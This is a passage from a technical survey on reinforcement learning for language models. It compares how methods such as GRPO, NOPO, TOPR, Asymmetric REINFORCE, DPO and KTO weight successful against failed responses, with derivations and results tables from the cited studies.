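$$m_S\,g_S-m_F\,g_F,\qquad m_S=w_S\,p,\quad m_F=w_F\,(1-p)$$

Here g<sub>S</sub> is the average direction in parameter space that makes a successful response more probable, and g<sub>F</sub> is the corresponding direction for a failed response. The numbers m<sub>S</sub> and m<sub>F</sub> are the total weights on successes and failures.

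GRPO keeps these totals equal. If 90% of responses succeed, each success has an advantage of +1/3 and each failure −3, so the totals are 0.9 × 1/3 and 0.1 × 3, both 0.3. Any rule that subtracts the group mean and then multiplies every advantage by the same number is balanced in this way. Other rules are not. Each cell below gives the total weight on successes, then on failures:

| Rule | 10% succeed | 50% succeed | 90% succeed |
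|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Mean subtracted, then divided by the mean | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Rewards of +1 and −1, no baseline | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| Rewards of +0.1 and −1, no baseline | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.50 | 0.09 / 0.10 |
| Median as baseline | 0.10 / 0 | 0.50 / 0 | 0 / 0.10 |
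| Success counts only if it is the only one in eight | 0.05 / 0 | 0.004 / 0 | 0.00 / 0 |

The balanced rules still differ in which prompts they emphasise. Dividing by the mean gives most weight to hard prompts, whereas GRPO gives most to prompts that the policy solves about half the time. Under plain rewards of +1 and −1, which are unbalanced, the policy learns mostly from failures on hard prompts and mostly from successes on easy ones. A median baseline, also unbalanced, does the opposite and switches abruptly at a 50% success rate.

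### Why the balance matters at all

As explained earlier, with unlimited fresh samples and only two reward values, the balance changes only the step size for a single prompt. The average directions satisfy p g<sub>S</sub> + (1 − p) g<sub>F</sub> = 0, so pushing failures down moves the model in the same direction as pushing successes up. Any other effect of the balance must come from small samples, from parameters shared between prompts, or from responses that are slightly out of date.

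A small example shows how sampling alone can make a difference. Suppose a policy has two correct answers, A at 50% and B at 10%, and a wrong answer C at 40%. The softmax gradient gives these changes to the logits, for a step of size 1 after one sampled answer:

| Training | Sampled answer | How often | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | A | 50% | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Successes only | B | 10% | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
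| Failures only | C | 40% | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Average, either kind | | | +0.20 | +0.04 | −0.24 |

Training on failures and training on successes change B's probability by the same amount on average, but the individual updates differ. Training on failures raises it a little each time. Training on successes usually lowers it and occasionally raises it a lot, so in an unlucky run the policy can stop producing B before it has sampled B often enough. A group of eight responses contains no B in 43% of cases.

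The difference grows once the policy stops giving the wrong answer. Training on failures then makes no further updates. Training on successes continues to reinforce whichever correct answer the policy samples, so the policy can eventually lose the other correct answer by chance. GRPO also stops updating, because every response in the group has the same reward.

### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues tested both extremes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. For each batch, the policy produced eight responses to each of 1,024 problems. One run updated the policy only on correct responses, each with a reward of +1, and another only on incorrect ones, each with −1. Neither run used a baseline or a KL penalty. For comparison, they trained policies with PPO and GRPO, both using a small KL penalty. They then estimated Pass@k from 256 sampled answers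 to each test problem.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

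On MATH, training on failures alone came within a percentage point of PPO and GRPO at one attempt, although it never directly rewarded a correct answer. It also preserved the original model's ability to solve almost every problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training on successes alone lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by almost six percentage points, and the trained model did worse than the original with four or more attempts. The AIME results show the same pattern at 256 attempts, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is a single problem.

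Entropy followed the same pattern. It dropped quickly in the successes-only run and stayed close to its original level in the failures-only run, with PPO and GRPO in between. This fits the small example, in which success-only training keeps narrowing the policy after the errors are gone.

Some of the contrast may come from differences in update size. At a success rate of 75%, the total weight is 0.75 in the successes-only run and 0.25 in the failures-only run. If the optimiser did not correct for this difference, the successes-only policy moved further at each step. Decugis and colleagues found that a larger overall scale makes entropy fall faster, and they adjusted the learning rate for each rule before comparing entropy.

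Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined after hundreds of updates on failures alone. Keeping successes at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline. With that weighting, failures carry more total weight than successes until the policy solves 91% of its attempts, which is most of training, but the successes still reinforce correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, with that mode switched off. Training only on failures raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, both close to the 94.5% that the model achieves in thinking mode. Training only on successes did not improve Pass@1. The test favoured the failures-only method because the model already had the useful behaviour and mainly needed to stop doing something else.

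### Where one side is not enough

The result depends on the starting model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* with three models and a different set of mathematics problems, using DAPO as the method that learns from both successes and failures.

| Starting model | Successes only | Failures only |
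|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Training reward rose, but less than with both | Training reward rose, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the policy learned to guess answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuated, and the policy eventually produced garbled text |

Training on failures matched DAPO at 32 attempts only on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which is from the model family used in the first study. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to the lack of a target. Each update moves probability from likely tokens to others, and without any rewarded response to counter this, irrelevant tokens gradually become more likely.

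The training setups also differed. Zhu and colleagues made four updates on each batch of responses. Tang and colleagues made sixteen, so their later updates used more outdated samples. They also trained for 300 steps, long enough for the slow decline seen in the earlier study to appear. The garbled text may therefore reflect the length and setup of the run as well as the model.

On the distilled DeepSeek model, the failures-only policy did better on validation problems than the successes-only policy, even though its reward on the training problems was lower. Its responses also contained the largest share of word sequences that had not appeared earlier in training. Tang and colleagues call this discovery, but garbled text would also score well on this measure.

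They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math on both successes and failures, multiplying the advantages of one or the other by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than their absolute size, and doubling the weight on successes gave much the same training curves as halving the weight on failures. More weight on successes raised the training reward faster but reduced entropy and shortened the responses, and more weight on failures did the reverse. The best validation result came when failures counted twice as much as successes.

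This ratio is closer to the earlier weight of 0.1 than it seems. DAPO's advantages are balanced before the multiplication, so successes get half the total weight of failures at every success rate. With raw rewards of +0.1 and −1, the ratio of the totals rises with the success rate, from 0.1 when half the responses succeed to 0.5 when five in six do.

In a broader comparison, the rule that weights successes at 0.1 beat DAPO on all three models, by about one percentage point averaged over five benchmarks. Giving failures more weight than successes therefore helped even on the models that training on failures alone had damaged.

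Tang and colleagues improved on both by choosing which tokens get the extra weight. Their method, A3PO, strengthens the reward for unlikely tokens in correct responses and the penalty for likely tokens in incorrect ones. Both changes keep entropy up, and the second avoids the squeezing that penalties on unlikely tokens can cause. A3PO scored 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO on average. It gradually reduces the extra weight during training, because keeping it for too long could make performance collapse.

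### What each imbalance does to the model

Decugis and colleagues studied the balance between failures and successes in coding. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. One of their rules subtracts the group mean and divides the advantages of failures by a number δ. A δ of 0.5 doubles the weight on failures, and a δ above 1 reduces it.

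Giving successes more weight lowered the policy's entropy, because correct programs for the same problem tend to resemble each other and reinforcing them more strongly concentrates the policy on a narrow set of outputs. Giving failures more weight kept entropy high and made the policy learn quickly at first, but its reward later declined, its solutions became less varied and the balanced rule caught up.

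To explain the first effect, Decugis and colleagues derive a two-part formula for how a small update changes entropy. One part is the covariance between a response's advantage and its log-probability. If the responses that score well are already likely under the policy, training makes them more likely and entropy falls. This happens under every rule. The other part, which they call drift, is the difference between the total weights on successes and failures, multiplied by the current entropy, so it is zero for a balanced rule.

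The covariance part of the formula is sound, but the drift part is doubtful. As printed, the formula implies that entropy rises when successes outweigh failures, but according to the text and the experiments it falls. A more basic problem is that the drift comes from the average advantage, and adding a constant to every advantage does not change the average update over fresh samples. An exact calculation under the same assumptions would therefore contain no drift. The measured link between entropy and the balance of successes and failures may still be real, because the training software generated responses and updated the policy asynchronously, and small batches favour whatever the policy happened to sample.

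The second effect showed up in the network's weights. Decugis and colleagues subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones and examined the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into a logit for each token. They measured how much of the change lay along a single direction. If all of the change lies along one direction, the model has learned only one pattern of raising and lowering token logits, which it applies more or less strongly depending on the context.

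| Model | Weight on failures relative to successes | Share of the change along one direction | Share of all weight change in the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 62% | under 10% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2 | 96% | 88.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.25 | 45.6% | 4.0% |

After 500 updates, the change in the 7-billion-parameter model lay mostly along one direction under every rule. Balanced training gradually added other directions, while training that favoured failures kept the change mostly along the first. That direction made almost every token that doesn't belong in a program less likely, such as Chinese, Russian or Thai text. This quickly avoids some failures but can't teach the model to solve harder problems.

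The proposed cause is that failures have less in common than successes. Apart from the shared direction, the internal states behind correct responses were about two to four times as correlated as those behind failed ones. When training adds up many unrelated failures, their individual effects largely cancel, leaving what they share. In a further test that supports this account, periodically moving the last four layers back towards their starting weights erased most of the gains from weighting failures more heavily, but helped the balanced run.

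The effect looks weaker in the larger model. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to scale, but the weighting could also explain part of the difference, because failures had only 1.25 times the weight of successes in the larger model, compared with twice the weight in the smaller one.

Their test scores also leave room for doubt about how harmful a preference for failures is. For the 7-billion-parameter model:

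| Training | LiveCodeBench, Pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, Pass@100 | AIME 2024, Pass@1 | AIME 2024, Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 52.2% | 32.6% | 78.1% |
| Balanced weights | 37.4% | 62.5% | 37.9% | 81.4% |
| Failures doubled | 35.7% | 60.5% | 43.1% | 79.2% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 44.5% | 83.7% |

Doubling the weight on failures gives the same ratio that did best in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. Here it did slightly worse on coding. On mathematics, which the reinforcement learning did not include, it did better with one attempt and worse with a hundred, though most of these gaps are within the reported spread.

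With the 32-billion-parameter model, a rule that gives failures more weight only on prompts the policy solves more than half the time raised Pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 58.4% to 70.3%. On coding, it matched balanced weights. Giving failures more weight may therefore help on easy prompts, where the few remaining errors are all that is left to learn from.

Decugis and colleagues propose FADE, a method that changes the balance between failures and successes during training. It starts with equal weights and an emphasis on hard prompts that fades as the success rate rises. Once entropy falls below a target, FADE sets δ to one minus the shortfall, with a minimum of 0.3. A shortfall of 0.3 gives a δ of 0.7, so failures count 1.4 times as much as successes. On coding, FADE gave clear gains over balanced weights at 7 billion parameters. At 32 billion, it led by 63.1% to 62.0% at one attempt, a difference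 within the spread.

### Checks that can only reject

A designer may also give failures more weight because the evidence for them is better. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied three checks of this kind: small sets of public tests for code, rules about format and domain for logic puzzles, and a language model that looks for errors in its own mathematics.

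Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), never rewards an approved response. It lowers the probability of each rejected response y to a prompt x using the loss

$$\frac{2}{\kappa}\log\!\big(1+e^{\kappa\Delta}\big),\qquad \Delta=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where Δ compares the response's probability under the policy with that under the reference model, and κ sets how abruptly the push fades. An ordinary penalty pushes equally hard however rare the response has become. With κ = 1, this loss pushes with weight 1 when the two probabilities are equal, 0.18 when the response is ten times rarer than under the reference model, and 0.02 when it is a hundred times rarer. The weight can also rise, up to 2, for a response that has become more common.

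The fading has less effect on fresh samples than you would expect from these numbers. The average of Δ over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so many of the failures the policy still produces get the full push or more. The push fades mainly for failures that have already become rarer than they were at the start.

NOPO also multiplies each group's loss by p, the share of responses that passed the check. If 4 of 16 responses pass, each rejected response gets a quarter of the usual weight. Before any fading, the total weight on failures is p(1 − p), the same as in GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. NOPO is therefore close to that version of GRPO with the rewards removed and a fading penalty added.

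Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately for each task. The first two number columns describe the check before training, and the others give Pass@16, judged by true correctness. The rule that favours failures comes from Zhu and colleagues.

| Task | Approved responses that were wrong | Wrong responses the check caught | Before training | GRPO | Failures favoured | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
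| TACO (code) | 64.5% | 87.9% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.6% | 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 24.0% | 89.2% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| CodeContests (code) | 20.7% | 91.3% | 41.2% | 43.8% | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic) | 73.0% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 79.4% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 46.3% | 12.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 75.3% |

Rejections were always correct on the first four tasks and 96% correct on the last. NOPO came first on every task in this table, and on four of five tasks with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. GRPO was slightly ahead on the fifth, OlympiadBench, where the larger model's check caught only 9% of wrong answers.

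With only one attempt, however, GRPO did better than NOPO on CodeContests, raising Pass@1 from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO reached only 26.9%. GRPO's typical answer therefore improved substantially even though some of the programs it rewarded were wrong. NOPO led from eight attempts onward, and with 512 attempts it solved 67.0% of problems, compared with 48.5% for GRPO and 51.1% for the untrained model. Results for different numbers of attempts cover only the two coding tasks with the most reliable approvals, so they do not show how GRPO's typical answer fares when most approvals are wrong.

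Training only on rejections can still reward mistakes. Lowering the probability of rejected responses raises the probability of others, including wrong ones that pass the check. On average over fresh samples, an ordinary penalty on rejected responses raises the check's approval rate exactly as rewarding approved ones would. NOPO's fading loss and group weight change this somewhat, but a shortcut that passes the tests still becomes more likely. NOPO's advantage probably comes more from preserving variety than from protecting against false approvals.

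### Groups in which every response fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, and such groups are common on hard prompts. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time produces no success in 66% of groups of eight. The compute used to generate those responses is wasted, even though each one is a known failure that the policy could learn from.

NOPO also gives such groups zero weight, but deliberately. Xu and colleagues argue that a group without any approved response doesn't show where the probability should go. The average directions derived above support this argument. For a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, the average direction of a failure is opposite to that of a success and only about a hundredth as strong. Nearly everything else in the update is noise from the particular failures sampled. Their ablation also supports the argument, because adding the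 group weight improved results over the fading loss alone.

Nan and colleagues took the opposite view in 2025 with Negative-enhanced Group Relative Policy Optimization (NGRPO), which adds an imaginary response with the maximum reward when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. With eight failures scored 0 and one imaginary success scored 1, the mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.31, so each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of 0. To keep these extra penalties from destabilising training, NGRPO clips updates from failures more tightly and updates from successes less tightly.

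The imaginary response restores a gradient but adds no information about the right answer. It can help when the policy keeps repeating one mistake and has a reasonable second choice, because penalizing a likely response spreads probability to the alternatives. If the second choice is also wrong, the penalty only moves the policy from one error to another.

### From automatic checks to reward models

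These results assume that each response is a success or a failure regardless of the policy's other responses. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues explain why a learned reward model breaks this assumption. When training subtracts the batch average from graded scores, whether a response is rewarded or penalised depends on the other responses. With rewards of +1 or −1, subtracting the average can't turn a correct answer into a penalised one. Zhu and colleagues limit their conclusions to these binary rewards and leave open how their method would work with graded ones.

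In ordinary RLHF, "favouring failures" therefore means pushing harder against every response below the average, even if all the responses are good. If all of them are bad, the least bad ones still count as successes. When eight harmful answers all fail a binary check, GRPO skips the group. A reward model rarely gives all eight exactly the same score, so GRPO reinforces the answers that score slightly above the mean.

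A designer could restore the distinction between failures and successes with a fixed threshold, for example by counting a response as a failure whenever a cost model gives it a positive score. The accounting above would then apply, but with graded scores, extra weight on failures can change the optimum.

The threshold must also be accurate. NOPO relies on rejections being almost always right, and a harm classifier may meet this condition on some prompts but not others. For instance, most of the responses that Llama 2's safety threshold flagged on Meta's test set were unsafe, but on ordinary prompts most of its flags would probably be false alarms. Giving failures extra weight would then mostly penalize harmless answers.

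Most of the runs that favoured either successes or failures also lacked the KL penalty that RLHF normally uses. Zhu and colleagues left it out of their one-sided runs because the results were better without it, and Tang and colleagues removed it altogether. Since the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, it would probably reduce both the loss of variety from favouring successes and the drift into garbled text from favouring failures. The best ratio of success weight to failure weight could therefore be different when the penalty is used.

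The measure of success also differs. Pass@256 matters when a program can check many attempts and keep the one that works. A chatbot's user normally sees one answer, so variety in RLHF is valuable only among acceptable responses. A policy that gives a harmful answer once in 256 attempts has a problem even if the other 255 are excellent.

Finally, failures were common in the mathematics and coding runs, but a serious violation in RLHF may be so rare that few groups contain one. Doubling the weight on failures does nothing to suppress the violation when a group contains no example of it. Adding prompts that elicit the violation more often would give the model more examples to learn from.

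## Learning from bad responses that another policy produced

Many training runs use responses that the current policy did not write. When generation and training run in parallel, the policy has already changed by the time some responses arrive. Developers also reuse expensive samples for several updates, and preference datasets contain text from people or other models. Penalizing such off-policy responses is riskier than penalizing fresh samples, because a bad response stays in the data after the policy has stopped producing it.

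### Why stored failures keep sinking

A policy that samples its own responses rarely produces a heavily penalised one again. Suppose a policy has two possible responses and gives the bad one a probability of 10%. If each penalty is a gradient step of size 1 on the log-probability, three penalties reduce that to about one in 2,900. But a stored dataset presents the bad response on every pass, even when the policy has almost stopped producing it. Ten passes reduce its probability to less than one in a billion, and the eleventh update is about as large as the tenth.

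Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, write down what such training maximises. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, it is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\;\sum_{y\ \text{bad}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

where μ is the policy that produced the data. The first sum has a maximum, which the policy reaches by imitating the good responses. The second part has none, because pushing a single stored failure towards probability zero raises the objective forever. The logits involved keep falling, and since all responses share parameters, the damage spreads to text that nobody penalised.

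Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, using 16 solutions that the model had written for each problem before training. With the uncorrected update, the model's accuracy improved at first, but then its performance collapsed, and by the end most of its answers lacked the phrase that should introduce the result. PPO avoided the collapse but made little progress, because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range.

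### Lowering the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, keep the simple update and adjust only the baseline V:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The method uses no probability ratio or clipping, and subtracts a baseline V from each reward. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, training with V = 0 makes the successful responses more likely and learns nothing from the failures, while training with V = 1 makes the failed responses less likely and learns nothing from the successes. Because the data are stored, the choice of V changes the final policy.

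Their theorem covers a policy with a separate logit for every response, trained on data with an average reward of V<sup>μ</sup>. If V is below V<sup>μ</sup>, the policy converges to

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y)-V)-\tau,\;0\big)}{V^\mu-V}$$

where τ makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy earns at least as much as the one that produced the data. If V equals V<sup>μ</sup>, the policy generally ends up with a single response, the one with the highest μ(y)(r(y) − V). If V is higher still, the outcome depends on the starting policy, and the guarantee of improvement no longer holds.

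Suppose 60% of the stored responses are good (reward 0.8), 10% are excellent (reward 1) and 30% are bad (reward 0). The average reward is 0.58. Treating each kind as one response, the formula gives these final policies:

| Baseline V | Good | Excellent | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 68% | 13% | 19% |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.58 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

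The excellent response survives only if V is below 0.4. Arnal and colleagues prove that such a limit exists in general. Below it, repeated rounds of training, each on data from the previous round's policy, lead to the best response. At V = 0.3, each further round multiplies the odds of excellent over good by 1.4. At V = −1, the factor is only 1.11, so too low a baseline slows training. At V = 0.9, training can even lead to the bad response if the starting policy already makes it much more likely than the others.

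The average reward is the critical value for V because it makes the weights r − V add up to zero over the data. If the sum is positive, training as a whole is imitation and has a target to settle on, but if the sum is zero, the logits drift apart at a constant speed forever. The usual practice of subtracting the group mean makes the sum exactly zero.

For language models, Arnal and colleagues therefore add an offset δV to the group-mean baseline and recommend a value of about −0.1. With rewards of +1 and −1 and half the responses correct, each correct response gets a weight of +1.1 and each wrong one −0.9. Decugis and colleagues list the recommended offset as +0.01, which contradicts the original advice and would give wrong responses more weight than correct ones.

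The experiments used competition mathematics and replaced the response-generating policy only once every 250 steps. With Llama 3.1 8B, all seven runs without an offset collapsed, while an offset of −0.1 kept training stable. Negative offsets closer to zero generally gave higher training accuracy, but at zero and above, larger offsets led to earlier collapse. Qwen2.5 3B behaved similarly. The method learned faster than GRPO and reached higher test accuracy, although Arnal and colleagues say this comparison needs further testing.

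A test by other researchers gave mixed results. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports one comparison in which Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored nine points higher on MATH500 but lower on the AMC and AIME competition problems.

### The offset as imitation

Adding a negative offset to the baseline works like adding a positive constant to every reward, and on off-policy data this moves the policy towards imitating the data. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, subtracting only the mean reward gives each a weight of zero. An offset of −0.1 gives each a weight of +0.1 instead, so training makes the wrong answers slightly more likely. Averaged over the data, the extra +0.1 contributes the gradient of −0.1 × KL(μ ‖ π), where μ is the policy that produced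 the data and π is the policy being trained.

In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), Yao, Chen and colleagues interpret Asymmetric REINFORCE this way, as ordinary REINFORCE plus a regularisation term. Arnal and colleagues had justified the offset by arguing that a policy has less to learn from another policy's failures. Both accounts describe the same update, but the imitation account makes it clearer that, in RLHF, the offset helps to preserve harm if the older policy was often harmful.

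Yao and colleagues also ask why subtracting the group mean works on old data. They derive the update without assuming fresh samples, as one gradient step towards a policy in which differences in reward match changes in log-odds. The derivation justifies only a single step, so longer training needs something to limit the updates. They find that clipping limits them in GRPO and matters much more than the probability ratio, and that a much wider clipping range than usual is often safe.

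Cao and colleagues prove that only two designs in a broad class of off-policy updates can leave an optimal policy unchanged once training reaches it. One weights each response by its full probability ratio, which varies wildly for long texts. The other includes the KL penalty in each response's reward and subtracts the right baseline, such as the group mean.

The second design stops pushing stored failures down at the right point. In the earlier example, the penalty is 0.5 and β = 0.1. At the optimum, the penalised response's probability relative to the others has been multiplied by exp(−5). The KL term then adds back 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which cancels the penalty. Every response now has the same total reward, so every advantage is zero and repeating the stored failure has no effect.

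Cao and colleagues show that when this design uses a lowered baseline, the learner is guaranteed to do about as well as a good policy even if the data cover only that policy. Without the lowered baseline, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the learner might adopt.

### Fading the penalty but not the reward

Lowering the baseline protects the policy by giving failures less influence. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, instead weakens the penalty on each failure as the policy abandons it. A good response always has weight 1. A bad one has the weight min(π(y)/μ(y), 1), where the ratio compares the probabilities of the whole response. The table shows the size of the weight when a response has become a hundred times rarer or more common than in the data:

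| Method | Good, rarer | Good, more common | Bad, rarer | Bad, more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate successes only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full probability ratio | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Ratio capped at 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

With fresh sampling, the penalty on a bad response fades automatically as the response becomes rare. TOPR restores this fading for failures that another policy produced, and NOPO's loss fades for a similar reason. TOPR drops the importance ratio for successes because the ratio would weaken the reward for a good response that has become rare, as in the argument for ASPO.

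TOPR ends at the same policy as imitating the successes alone when there is a single prompt, rewards are +1 and −1, and each response has a separate probability. The failures can therefore only help by speeding up training or by teaching the model something that carries over to other prompts. In the experiments, training on successes alone was stable but clearly less accurate than training on both with TOPR, which also outperformed DPO.

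Le Roux and colleagues then varied the baseline to change the share of the total weight given to successes. If half the data are correct, a baseline of 0.7 gives a success a weight of 0.3 and a failure 1.7, so successes get 15% of the total. Accuracy peaked when this share was between 10% and 20%, and fell markedly when it exceeded 50%. In another test, they kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the training batch with failures. After several rounds, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

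This seems to contradict Arnal and colleagues, who recommend giving failures less weight than successes. Fading probably explains the difference. It shrinks the penalties that would do the most damage, so the remaining ones can safely count for more. Without it, every stored failure keeps its full penalty, and a training run can tolerate only a limited weight on failures.

TOPR is harder to use with a learned reward model, because the sign of the reward decides which rule applies to a response and the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. With graded rewards, TOPR also no longer converges to the best policy, even for a single prompt. If all the rewards are positive, the trained model produces each response in proportion to its frequency in the data times its reward, so a common good answer can remain more likely than a rare excellent one.

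### Imbalance in asynchronous training

Computing a probability ratio requires the probabilities from the policy that generated each response. In asynchronous training, the system has to store them, match them to the right tokens and model version, and correct for numerical differences between the generating and training software. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) look for a method that uses only the current policy's probabilities.

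Each response contributes its advantage times S to the loss, where S is the response's average negative log-probability per token. The advantages in a group add up to zero, but the contributions may not, because S differs between responses. If a successful response has S = 0.3 and an old failed response has S = 3, with an advantage of equal size and opposite sign, the failed response's contribution is ten times as large. PPO's clipping normally keeps S close to its value when the response was sampled, but without clipping the failed responses can dominate the loss.

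A simple remedy is to multiply the advantages of failures by a fixed factor below 1. Liu and colleagues report that this made training substantially more stable, but the factor is the same for slightly outdated failures and for those the policy stopped producing long ago. ASymPO instead divides each response's loss by that response's current S, which makes the contributions of successes and failures cancel exactly.

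Responses that contribute equally to the loss can still produce unequal updates, because the gradient determines the update. Suppose all tokens in a response have the same probability. For a success with S = 0.3, that probability is 74% and the push on each token's logit is 0.26. For a failure with S = 3, the probability is 5% and the push is 0.95. Dividing by S changes the pushes to 0.86 for the success and 0.32 for the failure. ASymPO therefore reverses the imbalance in this example, which may be what stabilises training.

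Dividing by S in ASymPO also weakens the penalty only slowly as a failure becomes less likely. A failure whose tokens have an average probability of one in a million has S = 13.8, so its penalty keeps about 7% of its strength, and repeated passes still push the failure's probability down without limit. The same division weakens the reward for a success that has become rare, an effect TOPR is designed to avoid.

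### Preference pairs that lower both responses

DPO trains on stored pairs and so runs into the same problem. For a preferred response y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one y<sub>l</sub>, it maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

The DPO objective depends only on the gap between the two terms. As Le Roux and colleagues note, it can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls further. Suppose β = 0.1, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's by 30. The sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.92, which looks like successful training, but the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely. DPO's updates weaken as the gap widens, but nothing in the objective restores the preferred response's lost probability.

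Razin, Malladi and colleagues called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and studied which responses gain the probability. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". The model computes each token's logit from its internal state and that token's output vector, and the update moves the internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting the vectors largely cancels what the two words have in common, so the tokens whose vectors align with what remains gain most, and these can include the opposite answer.

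The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the pairs contained two refusals, so training lowered the probability of responses that closely resembled the ones it was meant to encourage. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations in the model largely prevented the problem.

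Similarity is only part of the explanation, because the squeezing effect also lowers the probability of preferred responses when the rejected one was already unlikely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in GRPO, which doesn't use stored pairs. Correct answers to some mathematics problems barely gained probability, or lost some, because wrong answers shared many of their steps. Weakening the penalty on those shared tokens helped.

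### Separate weights for desirable and undesirable examples

KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), needs no pairs. Each example is a response with a label, desirable or undesirable. Let ρ be the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. KTO maximises the average of

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

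where z<sub>0</sub> estimates the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model, and λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> are the weights on the two kinds of example.

KTO borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risky outcomes. In that account, people compare an outcome with a reference point, respond less to each additional gain or loss, and mind losses more than equal gains. KTO uses z<sub>0</sub> as the reference point and a sigmoid to produce the diminishing response, and setting λ<sub>U</sub> above λ<sub>D</sub> would express loss aversion.

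The sigmoid also limits how far KTO lowers the probability of stored failures. With β = 0.1 and z<sub>0</sub> = 0, an undesirable response whose log-probability has fallen by 50 gets less than 3% of its original push. For a 200-token response, that is an average fall of only 0.25 per token. KTO also hardly corrects an undesirable response that has become far more likely than under the reference model, because the push shrinks in that direction too.

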